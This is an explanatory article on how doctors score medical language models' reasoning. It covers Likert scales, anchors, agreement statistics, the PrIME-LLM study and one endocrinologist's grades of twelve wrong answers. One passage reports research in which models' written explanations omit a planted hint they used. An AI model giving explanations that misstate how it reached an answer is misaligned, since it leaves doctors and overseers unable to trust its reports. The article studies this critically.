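# How clinicians grade the reasoning of medical language models, and how far their grades can be relied on

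## What clinicians are asked to grade, and why accuracy is not enough

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read a description of a patient and write a diagnosis with an explanation. To judge the explanation, hospitals, developers and researchers often ask doctors to score it, usually from 1 to 5. They then treat the scores as evidence of how well the model reasons about patients.

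In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman is tired and constipated. Her blood calcium is high, and so is her level of parathyroid hormone, which raises calcium. A model correctly answers that she has primary hyperparathyroidism, meaning overactive parathyroid glands, but explains that the high calcium has suppressed her parathyroid hormone, as one would expect in this disease. Her hormone level is in fact raised, and a suppressed level would have pointed away from this diagnosis and towards other causes, including cancer. A doctor who mainly looks at the conclusion might give the answer a 4, while a colleague who imagines a trainee applying the same rule to the next patient might give it a 1.

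The doctor in this example is using a Likert scale, a rating scale of ordered points, though medical studies use the name for almost any such scale. The scale is ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as big as the step from 1 to 2. The doctor has no anchors, which are written descriptions of what an answer must look like to earn a given score. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, wrote an anchor for every point on a scale from 0 to 2. Two physicians scored the diagnostic tests that o1-preview, an OpenAI model, proposed for published cases. A plan nearly identical to what the patient's doctors had done earned 2, a plan that would have helped or reached the diagnosis by another test earned 1, and an unhelpful plan earned 0. The record of what the doctors had done served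 as the answer key, the reference against which a grader compares the model's answer. An answer key can also be an exemplary explanation or a list of items that the answer must contain.

In *ClinicRealm*, a study of how well models predict outcomes such as death in hospital, five clinicians gave each piece of reasoning three scores from 1 to 5, one for accuracy and safety, one for completeness, and one for clarity and usefulness. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) split the model's reasoning into segments and had clinicians label each one correct, incorrect or uncertain, based on whether it was "clinically appropriate, supported by the case, and safe to treat as trustworthy". With that method, the doctor in the invented case could mark the diagnosis correct and the sentence about the hormone incorrect, instead of combining both judgements in one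 number.

### What clinical reasoning consists of

These doctors are grading clinical reasoning, which has no agreed definition. Gruppen (2016) pointed out in *Clinical Reasoning* that many articles on the subject never define it. In Gruppen's working description, the physician combines medical knowledge with the first facts about a patient to form a picture of the problem, which guides what the physician finds out next.

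Medical schools divide the process into teachable parts. *Current status and ongoing needs for the teaching and assessment*, a survey of teachers and students, lists gathering and interpreting information about the patient, generating a differential diagnosis, planning tests and planning treatment. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, with the features that distinguish them. For the woman with high calcium, the findings are her symptoms and two blood results, and a good summary of the problem is "high calcium with high parathyroid hormone". Primary hyperparathyroidism is first on the list, an inherited condition that mimics it is lower, and measuring calcium in the urine helps tell them apart. The model named the right disease despite misreading a blood result.

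Doctors are less orderly than this list suggests. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes studies from the 1970s in which psychologists watched physicians think aloud with patients. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early, then looked for information to confirm or refute them. Medical students did the same, and the experts differed only in having better hypotheses. So an explanation can follow all the right steps in the right order and still rest on a beginner's hypotheses. The same research found that a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on another, which is a reason to be wary of grades based on a handful of cases.

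A doctor grading a model has only its text to go on. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, because the user asks for them or the developer trained the model to produce them. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish the reasoning outcome, or conclusion, from the reasoning behaviour, or the path to that conclusion. They found that most work on medical models measures only the outcome. The written steps are best called expressed reasoning, since they may differ from the computation that produced the answer. They still matter in practice because, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes, a physician can use a written explanation to check the rationale for a suggested diagnosis, and a bad explanation makes that check unreliable.

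### Right answers with wrong reasons

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do what the one in the invented case did. It tested four fairly small open models on 108 questions from the Spanish examination for specialist training, all with published commentary by physicians. The models had to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting every option. Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. One model correctly picked lung cancer as the cause of a smoker's newly clubbed fingers, but ruled out pulmonary fibrosis on the ground that it does not usually cause clubbing, although it is a classic cause. The models' confidence was no lower on correct answers with unsound reasons than on soundly reasoned ones, so it did not help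 identify them.

Those percentages are rough because another language model compared the reasons with the physicians' commentary, and no physician checked the results. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found it marking a sound reason as wrong when the option itself contained a negative, an error that inflates the figures. They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, gave flawed rationales for over a third of the image questions it got right.

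A model can also reach a wrong answer through partly correct reasoning, and *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one that did. If graders marked only the final answer, that model would get no credit and the hyperparathyroidism answer would get full marks. The same problem occurs in medical teaching, where supervisors on the wards often assess the end point and not the process, as *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* observes.

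### The PrIME-LLM study

The best-known recent evidence that final-answer accuracy overstates how well a model reasons comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026). The researchers gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They presented each case in stages, starting with the patient's history and adding examination findings and laboratory results. At each stage the model answered questions for which the manual offers several options, more than one of which may be right. Medical students matched the model's free text to the options and marked it against the manual's answer key. Each model went through every case three times, for a total of 16,254 responses.

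Mass General Brigham, the researchers' hospital group, reported in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

Those numbers come from different scoring methods. The 80% is a failure rate without partial credit, meaning a response fails unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect ones. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that, by this standard, the models also failed on up to 40% of final diagnoses. With partial credit, Peter Attia's *clinical performance of ai models* reports about 75% accuracy for differentials and roughly 85–95% for final diagnosis and management. A model can score 75% with partial credit and still fail about 80% of the time without it.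 For example, if a question has six options and a model has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, it will get all six right only 18% of the time.

| Measure | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| With partial credit | about 75% accurate | roughly 85–95% accurate |
| Without partial credit | more than 80% failed | less than 40% failed |

Differential diagnosis scores worse on both rows, so the weakness looks real, but it is unclear what kind of weakness it is. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. In an interview for Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, the study's senior researcher, worried about nearly the opposite problem, that a stroke patient might wait an extra hour while the model works through possibilities that should never have been on the list. The failure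 rate includes both lists that are too short and lists that are too long, without separating them.

The study is named after PrIME-LLM, a composite score that was meant to reward balance. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions) on a radar chart, and divided the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. Scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than overall accuracy, which ran from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of that spread comes from the geometry of the chart, though the researchers took it as a sign that the score captures differences that accuracy misses. The area ratio equals the average of the products of neighbouring accuracies, so a model with 0.90 in every area scores 0.81, and one with 0.80 in every area scores 0.64. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically,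 with a rank correlation of 0.98. The results for each area are more informative than the composite.

The 21 models were current when the researchers submitted the paper, but newer ones have since come out. Six were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1, o1-Pro, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5), five from Anthropic (from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus), six from Google (from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Pro), two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two from xAI (Grok 3 and Grok 4). The researchers switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting, so the figures are a baseline even for the models they tested. An outside physician quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) added that the cases are public and may have been in the models' training data, and that students did the grading.

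No doctors sat the same test, so nobody knows how many would fail it. Brodeur and colleagues did compare a model with doctors, under a different scoring rule, and the model did better. Physicians scored differential diagnoses for real emergency patients without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. In the version that Science published in April 2026, as summarised by epocrates, the model named the correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of 76 cases, against 50.0–55.3% for the attending physicians. On that scale, a list earns full marks if it contains the true diagnosis, whatever else is on it. The same list could fail under the PrIME-LLM rule because of one extra item. The two studies also used different cases and models, but much of their apparent conflict over differential diagnosis probably comes from what the graders had to count as right.

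### Reliability, validity and faithfulness

Both of those differential-diagnosis tests scored lists of possible diagnoses, not explanations. A list is still an outcome, though it comes earlier than the final diagnosis. When doctors score the explanation itself, it helps to separate three questions about their scores.

Reliability is the extent to which graders agree. If one doctor gives the hyperparathyroidism answer a 4 and another gives it a 1, the published score depends on who graded it. Researchers usually report agreement as either kappa or the intraclass correlation (ICC). Kappa measures agreement between graders beyond what chance alone would produce, and its weighted form penalises large differences more than small ones. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders or error.

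Validity is about whether the scores measure the quality of the reasoning. Two doctors who look only at the diagnosis will agree on a 5 for the hyperparathyroidism answer, and both will miss the error. Validity is disputed in another test by Brodeur and colleagues, in which physicians marked plans for managing five patients against a detailed list of points. The two graders agreed well. The model's median score was 86%, and that of doctors with conventional resources was 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter replying to the published paper, allenlimd objects that the gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". The objection in the title is serious because a marking scheme that gives points for each item named can favour whoever writes the longer list, and a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious.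 Educators have built and tested scales for the written reasoning of students and doctors, partly to deal with problems like this.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from accuracy, which concerns only whether the answer is correct. Suppose the model had written a flawless account of the woman's calcium and hormone levels. Every doctor might give it a 5, and the text might deserve it. The model could still have reached its answer by matching the case to a familiar exam question and produced the physiology afterwards. A grader cannot tell by reading the explanation. Finding out requires experiments on the model, such as planting a hint in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions using it. Afolabi and colleagues found that explanations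 often leave out the hint.

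## A detailed example: an endocrinologist grades twelve answers

*Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) is a small study that tested six openly available medical models on questions about children's hormones. All had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, so a hospital could run them on its own computers. A paediatric endocrinologist, a doctor who specialises in children's hormone disorders, then graded the best model's explanations for twelve of its wrong answers, one at a time, from 1 to 5. The researchers published every score with a comment.

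The questions came from the Pediatric Endocrine Self-Assessment Program, a question bank from the Endocrine Society that specialists use to test themselves. The 2021–2022 edition has 100 questions, and the researchers dropped nine that depend on images or graphs. Each of the remaining 91 has five options and an official explanation of why each option is right or wrong. The researchers used these explanations as the answer key.

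The highest-scoring model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, got about 35% of the questions right. *Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models for Pediatric Endocrinology*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the count as 32 of 91. Guessing would get about 18 right. Three other models (Diabetica-o1, Diabetica-7B and Meditron3-8B) scored between 30% and 34%. With so few questions, the margin of error around 35% runs from 26% to 45%, so any of the four could be the best. ClinicalGPT-base-zh did no better than guessing, and MedFound-7B usually failed to select an option.

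Three reviewers without medical training read the answers to determine which option each model had chosen, and asked two clinicians about the unclear ones. The researchers had planned to use GPT-4o for this, but found its responses too inconsistent.

### From 91 questions to twelve answers

The researchers asked the models every question using two prompts. The first asked for the most likely answer and the reasoning behind it, in one paragraph. The second asked for a choice and then the reasoning steps, with no length limit. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B got 59 questions wrong under each prompt, but it chose the same option both times on only 64% of the questions.

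For each wrong answer, the researchers showed the model the question again with two explanations, its own and the official one, and asked which made more clinical sense. A model's choice can depend on the order of the explanations, so the researchers asked twice, reversing the order the second time.

| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's choice | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Official explanation in both orders | 27 | 21 |
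| Official explanation in one order only | 19 | 26 |
| Official explanation in neither order | 8 | 4 |
| No clear choice | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 59 | 58 |

The second column is one short of the 59 wrong answers, and the paper does not explain the gap.

Expert time was scarce, so the endocrinologist read only the answers for which the model never preferred the official explanation, 8 in one group and 4 in the other. Cases 27 and 94 are in both groups, so the twelve answers cover ten different questions.

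The twelve are about a tenth of the model's 118 wrong answers, selected by the model's own choices. The model chose the official explanation in both orders far more often than its own, although D'Amario and colleagues describe it as biased towards its own explanations. A model that chose at random each time would pick its own explanation twice in about a quarter of cases, or 13 or 14 of the 54 clear results under the first prompt. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B did so in 8. Some of the twelve may therefore be there by chance, and not because the model reliably chooses its own explanation in those cases. Case 94 under the second prompt looks like an example. In one of the two comparisons, the model wrote that the data pointed strongly to the official answer, then named its own explanation as the better one.

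### The scale, and two frameworks called CLEVER

The endocrinologist gave each answer a single score for clinical reasoning, which D'Amario and colleagues define as how well the content matches the diagnostic reasoning doctors use in practice. The paper does not define each of the five points on the scale, so readers can work out how a 3 differs from a 4 only by comparing the comments.

The item comes from CLEVER, a framework with eight measures, including summarising medical records, diagnostic reasoning and managing risk. Liu and colleagues published it in *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (Nature Medicine, 2025), along with MedFound, a diagnostic model with 176 billion parameters. The MedFound-7B that did so badly on the endocrinology questions is a much smaller model from the same family.

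Using one measure out of eight saves the grader time, but with risk management left out, an explanation that could lead to harmful treatment is graded on the same scale as one that omits the name of a gene. The measure also fits some of the questions poorly, because it concerns diagnostic reasoning, while several of the twelve answers are about which test to do first, how to treat a known disease, or which genetic change is most common.

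An unrelated framework is also called CLEVER. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with two medical models from John Snow Labs, the company that ran the study. Doctors compared answers without knowing which model had written them. On factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, they chose the better answer, called it a tie or rejected both. For summaries of clinical text, they preferred the company's smaller model on factuality 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25%.

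Those percentages show which answer the doctors liked more, and none of the three criteria is reasoning. The doctors also agreed poorly with one another. When they compared the smaller model with GPT-4o on factuality, the ICC for a single grader was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version of the statistic, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Individually they were more consistent, repeating about 83% of their own choices two weeks later. Their independence is hard to judge because Kocaman and colleagues describe them in one place as employees and in another as outside hires with no previous exposure to the models.

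### The twelve scores

The endocrinologist's scores under the first prompt were 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 3.1. All four scores under the second prompt were 2. The descriptions below condense the grader's comments, except in the last row, which uses the study's own label because the comment does not fit the question.

| Prompt | Case | Score | What the endocrinologist found |
|---|---|---|---|
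| First | 27 | 3 | Generally correct, but missed the diagnosis of 5-alpha reductase deficiency |
| First | 36 | 4 | A reasonable choice that the grader would also consider |
| First | 37 | 4 | Generally correct, and considered the official answer first |
| First | 57 | 4 | Generally correct; some hospitals would do the same test |
| First | 60 | 3 | Got part of the hormone pattern right |
| First | 71 | 2 | Did not recognise a thyroid cancer as low risk |
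| First | 75 | 2 | Missed the biochemical pattern that the question turned on |
| First | 94 | 3 | Some true statements, but missed the most common genetic change in children |
| Second | 27 | 2 | Worse reasoning, with wrong statements about the hormone levels |
| Second | 34 | 2 | Some false physiology and an unhelpful test |
| Second | 49 | 2 | Misread laboratory results as hypothyroidism |
| Second | 94 | 2 | Failure of factual recall |

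The averages are not a fair comparison of the two prompts, because they mostly cover different questions and four answers are too few to compare with eight. Only cases 27 and 94 allow a direct comparison, and each scored one point lower under the second prompt. The model missed the diagnosis in case 27 both times, so right-or-wrong marking would have given the two answers the same score. The endocrinologist's comments show that the second answer scored lower because it also misdescribed hormone levels given in the question.

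### Three errors explained

**The missed hormone ratio (case 27).** Before birth, male genitals develop in response to two hormones, testosterone and the more potent dihydrotestosterone (DHT). The enzyme 5-alpha reductase, made from the gene SRD5A2, converts testosterone into DHT. A child with male (XY) chromosomes who lacks a working enzyme can have plenty of testosterone but too little DHT. According to *An evaluation of cases of disorders of sex development related to SRD5A2*, such a child's genitals may look entirely female, ambiguous, or male but underdeveloped.

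The traditional clue is the ratio of testosterone to DHT, which rises when the conversion fails. The endocrinologist wanted the model to identify a ratio of 10 to 1 and conclude that the enzyme was the problem. Under the first prompt, the model's reasoning was sensible but didn't get that far, so the endocrinologist gave it a 3.

The grader calls that ratio "needed" for the diagnosis, which is stricter than the evidence from patients supports. In *Clinical characteristics and genotype–phenotype correlation analysis in 279 patients*, a study of people with the deficiency, only 14 of the 33 infants whose ratio was measured before any stimulation test had a ratio above 10. Genetic testing is more reliable. The model still deserved to lose marks for misdescribing the hormone levels, but another endocrinologist might reasonably put less weight on the ratio.

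**The fall in T4 (case 49).** The thyroid gland releases a hormone called T4, and the pituitary gland releases another, TSH, that stimulates the thyroid. The question is not public, but the grader mentions a large drop in T4 and no evidence of over-treatment. So the patient was probably a child taking medicine for an overactive thyroid, most likely from Graves' disease, in which the immune system overstimulates the gland.

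For such a child, a large drop in T4 is usually the aim of treatment. The model seems to have taken it as a sign of hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid. Treatment has gone too far if T4 is below the normal range, whatever the size of the drop. *Late Recurrence of Graves' Hyperthyroidism With Thyroid Eye Disease* describes an adult whose treatment went slightly too far. The patient's T4 fell only from 1.13 to 0.81, but the lower limit of normal was 0.92, so the doctors reduced the dose.

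TSH is less useful early in treatment. According to *Graves' disease*, an article on treating the condition in children, about a third of patients still have suppressed TSH six months after diagnosis, so doctors should adjust the dose based on thyroid hormone levels instead. A doctor who followed the model's reading of case 49 might cut back a medicine that was working.

**The low-risk cancer (case 71).** After surgery for the common types of thyroid cancer, patients take thyroid hormone. A high dose also lowers TSH, which can help because any remaining cancer cells may respond to it. The right TSH level depends on the risk that the cancer will return. *Nodular Goiter as the Presenting Symptom of DICER1 Tumor Predisposition Syndrome* explains that the American Thyroid Association sorts children's thyroid cancers into three risk groups by whether they have spread to nearby lymph nodes or distant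 organs, and that the group determines the TSH target.

The patient in case 71 had a large thyroid nodule, but the cancer was low risk. The model did not distinguish size from risk and so, the endocrinologist thought, recommended suppressing TSH too aggressively. A large tumour can still be low risk. *Thyroid cancer*, a report from a children's referral centre, describes two low-risk patients whose surgeons left the lymph nodes in place because the tumour had not spread beyond the thyroid.

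*When Guidelines Meet Reality* lists an irregular heartbeat, heart failure and loss of bone density among the possible harms of too much TSH suppression, and notes that strong suppression has not clearly reduced recurrence in low-risk patients who have responded well to treatment. Doctors also make the mistake of suppressing TSH too much. According to *A Qualitative Study of Clinician Barriers and Facilitators to De-escalation*, patients with low-risk cancer and no recurrence still receive suppressive doses for years, although 2025 guidelines recommend a normal TSH for them.

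Cases 49, 71 and 75 all scored 2. In cases 49 and 71, the model made errors that could change a child's treatment. In case 75, it failed to recognise a biochemical pattern, but the endocrinologist admitted needing to look up the answer too, because it was "really a question about facts". Someone deciding whether to let doctors use the model would want to know which kind of error lay behind each score, and only the comments show this.

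D'Amario and colleagues conclude that only two of the twelve answers contain factually incorrect statements, and that the model's reasoning tends to be coherent but incomplete. The two are evidently the answers to cases 27 and 34 under the second prompt, which the study labels "wrong statements". This count treats the hypothyroidism in case 49 as a misinterpretation. A stricter reader would call it a false statement about the patient, which would raise the count to at least three.

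### When the grader defends the wrong answer

Three of the twelve answers scored 4, although the answer key marks them all wrong. Case 36 appears to concern a change of medication. The endocrinologist called the model's choice "not totally unreasonable" and would consider it too.

Cases 37 and 57 both involve the ACTH stimulation test. ACTH is a pituitary hormone that prompts the adrenal glands to make cortisol, which the body needs to cope with illness and other stress. In the test, a doctor injects synthetic ACTH and checks whether cortisol rises. The question in case 37 was about the order of investigations. The endocrinologist found it tricky and might have done the stimulation test as well. In case 57, the patient had taken steroids for a long time, which can leave the adrenal glands underactive. The endocrinologist wrote that some medical centres would do the test and that "we would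 probably do" it for a patient in hospital.

The answer key may still be right, because these exam questions ask for the best of five options and give no marks for an acceptable second choice. In practice, the best choice can depend on whether the patient is in hospital or what the local centre usually does. The 35% accuracy therefore measures how often the model picked the examiners' preferred option. It gave an answer that a specialist could accept slightly more often.

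Judging by these gradings, the difference is small. Counting all three answers as correct would raise the model's score under the first prompt from 32 to 35 of 91, or 38%. The 51 answers that the endocrinologist did not read could include more defensible ones, but the filter makes it unsafe to extrapolate. A model might stick to its own explanation because the explanation is good, and the filter would then have selected an unusually high number of defensible answers.

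The grader also found fault with the question in case 34, calling it strange. It involved insulinoma, an insulin-producing tumour that is extremely rare at the patient's age. The model almost chose the official answer in both case 34 and case 37, but scored 2 in the first and 4 in the second. The comments suggest that it scored lower in case 34 because it chose a test of little use and made false statements about physiology, whereas in case 37 it chose a test that the grader might have ordered. At least in these cases, the endocrinologist was grading the argument as well as how close the answer was to the official one.

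### How much weight twelve scores can bear

The gradings show that a specialist can find real differences among answers that would all be marked equally wrong on an exam, but they don't show how reliable the scores are. Only one doctor graded the answers, and D'Amario and colleagues report no second scoring by that doctor or anyone else. There is therefore no way to know whether another endocrinologist would have given case 36 a 4 or a 2.

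Larger studies in the same specialty have used more graders. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five endocrinologists scored 300 treatment recommendations from 1 to 5 on each of six items. Thirty-two of the recommendations were considered potentially risky by at least one of the five. With a single grader, the study would have recorded only the risks that doctor noticed. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, two endocrinologists and a cardiologist scored answers independently and blind, after discussing two practice cases to agree on what the scale meant.

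The sample also has no correct answers, so nobody can check whether the endocrinologist would have scored them higher, or how many of the model's 32 correct answers rested on bad reasoning, as the hyperparathyroidism answer did in the invented case. The comments show that the grader knew the official answers, which may have lowered some scores. A doctor who read the explanation for case 57 without knowing that it was officially wrong might have given it a 5.

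The comment printed for case 94 under the second prompt repeats the comment for case 49 word for word. It discusses T4 and hypothyroidism, but case 94 is about the genetic cause of a 16-year-old's thyroid cancer. The score is probably genuine, because the study's summary table gives case 94 its own label, "factual recall failure", which fits the question. But the endocrinologist's reasons are missing for one of the four answers graded under the second prompt.

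The study compares the doctor's scores with ratings from the model itself, but the two measure different things. The doctor judged whether an explanation was good medicine, while HuatuoGPT-o1-8B rated how far its explanation agreed with the official one, from 0 for no agreement to 5 for perfect agreement. Ten of the model's twelve ratings were exactly 4, and D'Amario and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is more forgiving than the endocrinologist. But in case 36, an explanation could disagree completely with the official one and still be good medicine, so a 4 from the doctor and a 0 from the model would not contradict each other. Even as a measure of agreement, the model's ratings are not very informative because they hardly vary. The model gave a 4 to answers that the doctor scored 2, 3 and 4.

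The six systems date from 2023 to 2025 and are tiny compared with the leading models of late 2026, so the 35% does not show how those models would score. The example will probably be useful for longer as an illustration of how an endocrinologist's judgement can differ from an answer key than as a measure of the model's performance.

Even for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, each score applies to one piece of text that the model might not write again. When the researchers reran the first prompt on a different graphics card with a newer version of the software that operates it, the model chose the same option on only 60% of the questions, even though they had switched off the randomness in its choice of words. In another trial, they changed only the software function that generated the text, and asked about a short boy with bowed legs and an unusual head shape. In one run the model diagnosed hypochondroplasia,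 an inherited disorder of bone growth, and in the other it diagnosed severe vitamin D deficiency. It explained both diagnoses confidently, and a doctor who graded one explanation would have learned little about the other.

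## Writing the scale

The paediatric endocrinologist graded on a five-point scale with no written definitions of the points. To avoid that, whoever writes a scale has to decide what to score, how many points to allow, what an answer must look like to earn each score, and whether to add the scores together. Medical schools faced the same decisions long before language models existed.

### Scales for students and residents

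IDEA is a tool for grading the notes that medical students write when a patient is admitted to hospital. The letters stand for interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning and alternatives. The student should sum up the patient's problem, list the possible diagnoses, and explain why the leading one fits and the others fit less well. Revised-IDEA, or R-IDEA, assesses the same elements for qualified doctors in training and gives a total score from 0 to 10.

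Brodeur and colleagues used R-IDEA to grade o1-preview on 20 virtual patients from a teaching programme, each presented in four stages. Of the model's 80 write-ups, 78 got a perfect score. In an earlier study of the same cases, senior physicians got perfect scores on 28 of 80 write-ups and residents on 16 of 80. The two graders of o1-preview agreed on 79 of the 80 write-ups, with a kappa of 0.89. Nearly every score was the maximum, so the kappa depends on a handful of write-ups and the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

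A scale on which a 2024 model almost always gets full marks also does little to show whether a later model is better. And a model can get a perfect score without naming every dangerous disease. For 18 of the same cases, the researchers had a list of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage. The model named a median of 92% of them, but in a quarter of the cases it named 62% or fewer, and its results were not significantly better than the doctors'.

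The Assessment of Reasoning Tool, or ART, helps teachers discuss a case with a learner. It covers how well learners gather information to test hypotheses, represent the problem, prioritise the differential diagnosis, choose worthwhile tests, and reflect on their own thinking. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that even trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement on ART's reasoning scores. Those examiners were grading human learners, whom an examiner can question. The information-gathering part of the tool also fits models badly, since a model that receives the whole case in one prompt has no chance to gather information.

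### What to score

Jiang and colleagues drew on these tools and on tests of language models to write a rubric with seven domains.

| Domain | What the grader scores |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether statements are correct and claims about the patient have support in the record |
| Reasoning process | Whether each step is justified, the steps connect, none is redundant and none is missing |
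| Diagnostic reasoning | Summary of the problem, differential diagnosis, choice of tests, claims about causes |
| Reasoning about time | Use of the right period, trends, order of events, course of the illness |
| Uncertainty | Confidence, response to new evidence, requests for missing information |
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, avoiding harm, resisting a user's wrong suggestion |
| Communication | Clarity, fit to the reader, following instructions |

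The full scoring sheet has room for 23 scores and a count of unsupported claims. Grading twelve answers could therefore require up to 276 scores, whereas the endocrinologist gave twelve. The actual number would be lower because many items do not apply to a given case, but the scoring would still take doctors considerable time.

Using fewer, broader criteria saves time, but a criterion that covers too much is hard to score. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had language models play panels of specialists giving second opinions on difficult published cases. Physicians graded the opinions on eight criteria, and the researchers used those grades to adjust the instructions of a model grader. One criterion, the quality of the final conclusion, combined clarity, use of evidence, agreement with the known diagnosis and suitable caution. The model grader's average error on it was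 1.67 points on a scale of 0 to 3, compared with 0.50 for management. Some of that error may come from the model grader's own weakness, but a doctor would struggle too, because a clear, well-argued conclusion that names the wrong disease has no obvious place on the scale.

### How many points, and what each one means

Bokov and colleagues use a four-point scale with the same general anchors for every criterion. An answer earns 0 if it does not meet the criterion, 1 if it has a major deficiency, 2 if it is mostly adequate with a noticeable limitation, and 3 if it is fully convincing. The scale has no middle score, so an undecided grader must choose between 1 and 2 by judging whether the deficiency is major.

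Jiang and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 5, with separate anchors for each item. Neither group tested whether its number of points works better than another. Extra points help only if graders can tell neighbouring points apart, which depends mostly on the anchors.

The hyperparathyroidism answer named the right disease but said that the patient's parathyroid hormone was suppressed, when it was raised. On the Jiang rubric, factual accuracy is 2 for significant errors that are not immediately dangerous and 1 for errors that could directly harm the patient. A 2 seems right, since the diagnosis would still lead to suitable care. Validity, which concerns whether each step of the reasoning is justified, is harder to grade. An answer earns 2 if important conclusions do not follow from the stated evidence, and 1 if it contains fundamental errors that "invalidate the conclusion or could lead to harmful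 management". A suppressed hormone would be evidence against the diagnosis, so the conclusion does not follow, which fits a 2. But a doctor worried that the same error could harm another patient could defend a 1. With these anchors, the two doctors who began with a 4 and a 1 might still disagree, but only between a 2 and a 1.

For some items, Jiang and colleagues describe only scores of 1, 3 and 5. They tell researchers either to write descriptions for 2 and 4 before grading starts or to use three categories, so that graders do not make up their own rules for those scores.

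An anchor can also contradict its criterion. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) gave five models 180 short cases in English and French. Two general practitioners graded every answer on an 18-point scale.

| Criterion | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Use and interpretation of facts in the case | 5 |
| Logical structure | 4 |
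| Accuracy of medical knowledge from outside the case | 3 |
| Final diagnosis | 3 |
| Expression | 2 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1 |

By definition, graders should judge logical structure independently of whether the content is accurate. Yet under its anchors, coherent reasoning scores 4 if it heads for the correct diagnosis and 3 if it heads for an incorrect one. A wrong diagnosis can therefore lower the total score by up to six of the 18 points: one under logical structure, two under final diagnosis, and up to three under use of facts, where one of the anchors is "Analysis leads to incorrect diagnosis".

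The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, had a median score of 18 in both languages, so at least half of its grades were perfect. Bazoge and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their ability to detect small differences, the same problem as with R-IDEA. Trying the scale on a few of the best model's answers would have revealed this before the doctors graded 1,800 answers each.

### Missing parts and repeated errors

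A scale needs a rule for scoring answers that lack something it covers. Bazoge and colleagues give 3 out of 3 for outside knowledge when the model uses none, and full marks for differential diagnosis when the case does not require one. They did not want to penalise a model for leaving out what it did not need.

The rule gives marks too easily to answers with little content. Suppose a model paraphrases the case in good English without connecting the facts and then names the wrong disease. It gets 1 for use of facts, 3 for outside knowledge, 1 for logic, 2 for expression and 1 for the diagnosis, a total of 8 out of 18, or 9 if the case calls for no differential diagnosis. Bazoge and colleagues think the default marks may have inflated the scores of BioMistral-7B, a small medical model that often wrote very little. The effect was probably modest, because that model got full marks for outside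 knowledge in only about a third of its grades.

The Jiang rubric has no default marks. Before anyone sees an answer, each case's writers decide which items the question can bring out, and graders mark the rest "not applicable". Those items don't count toward any average. Graders may not mark an item "not applicable" just because the model left it out. If the question asked for a differential diagnosis and the answer has none, that item gets a low score.

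"Indeterminate" means that the item applies but the grader cannot judge it. The grader gives a reason instead of a number, and the researchers withhold the average for that domain and report how often this happened. Both labels would have helped the endocrinologist, who had to score diagnostic reasoning in answers about treatment and genetics.

Jiang and colleagues also try to stop one error from looking like several. The grader records each error once, with an identifying number and the item it mainly affects. An error may lower the score on another item only if it has a separate consequence there, and the grader notes the link. In the hyperparathyroidism answer, the misread hormone belongs under factual accuracy, but it also lowers the validity score because the argument no longer supports the diagnosis. A reader of the sheet would see that both low scores come from the same mistake.

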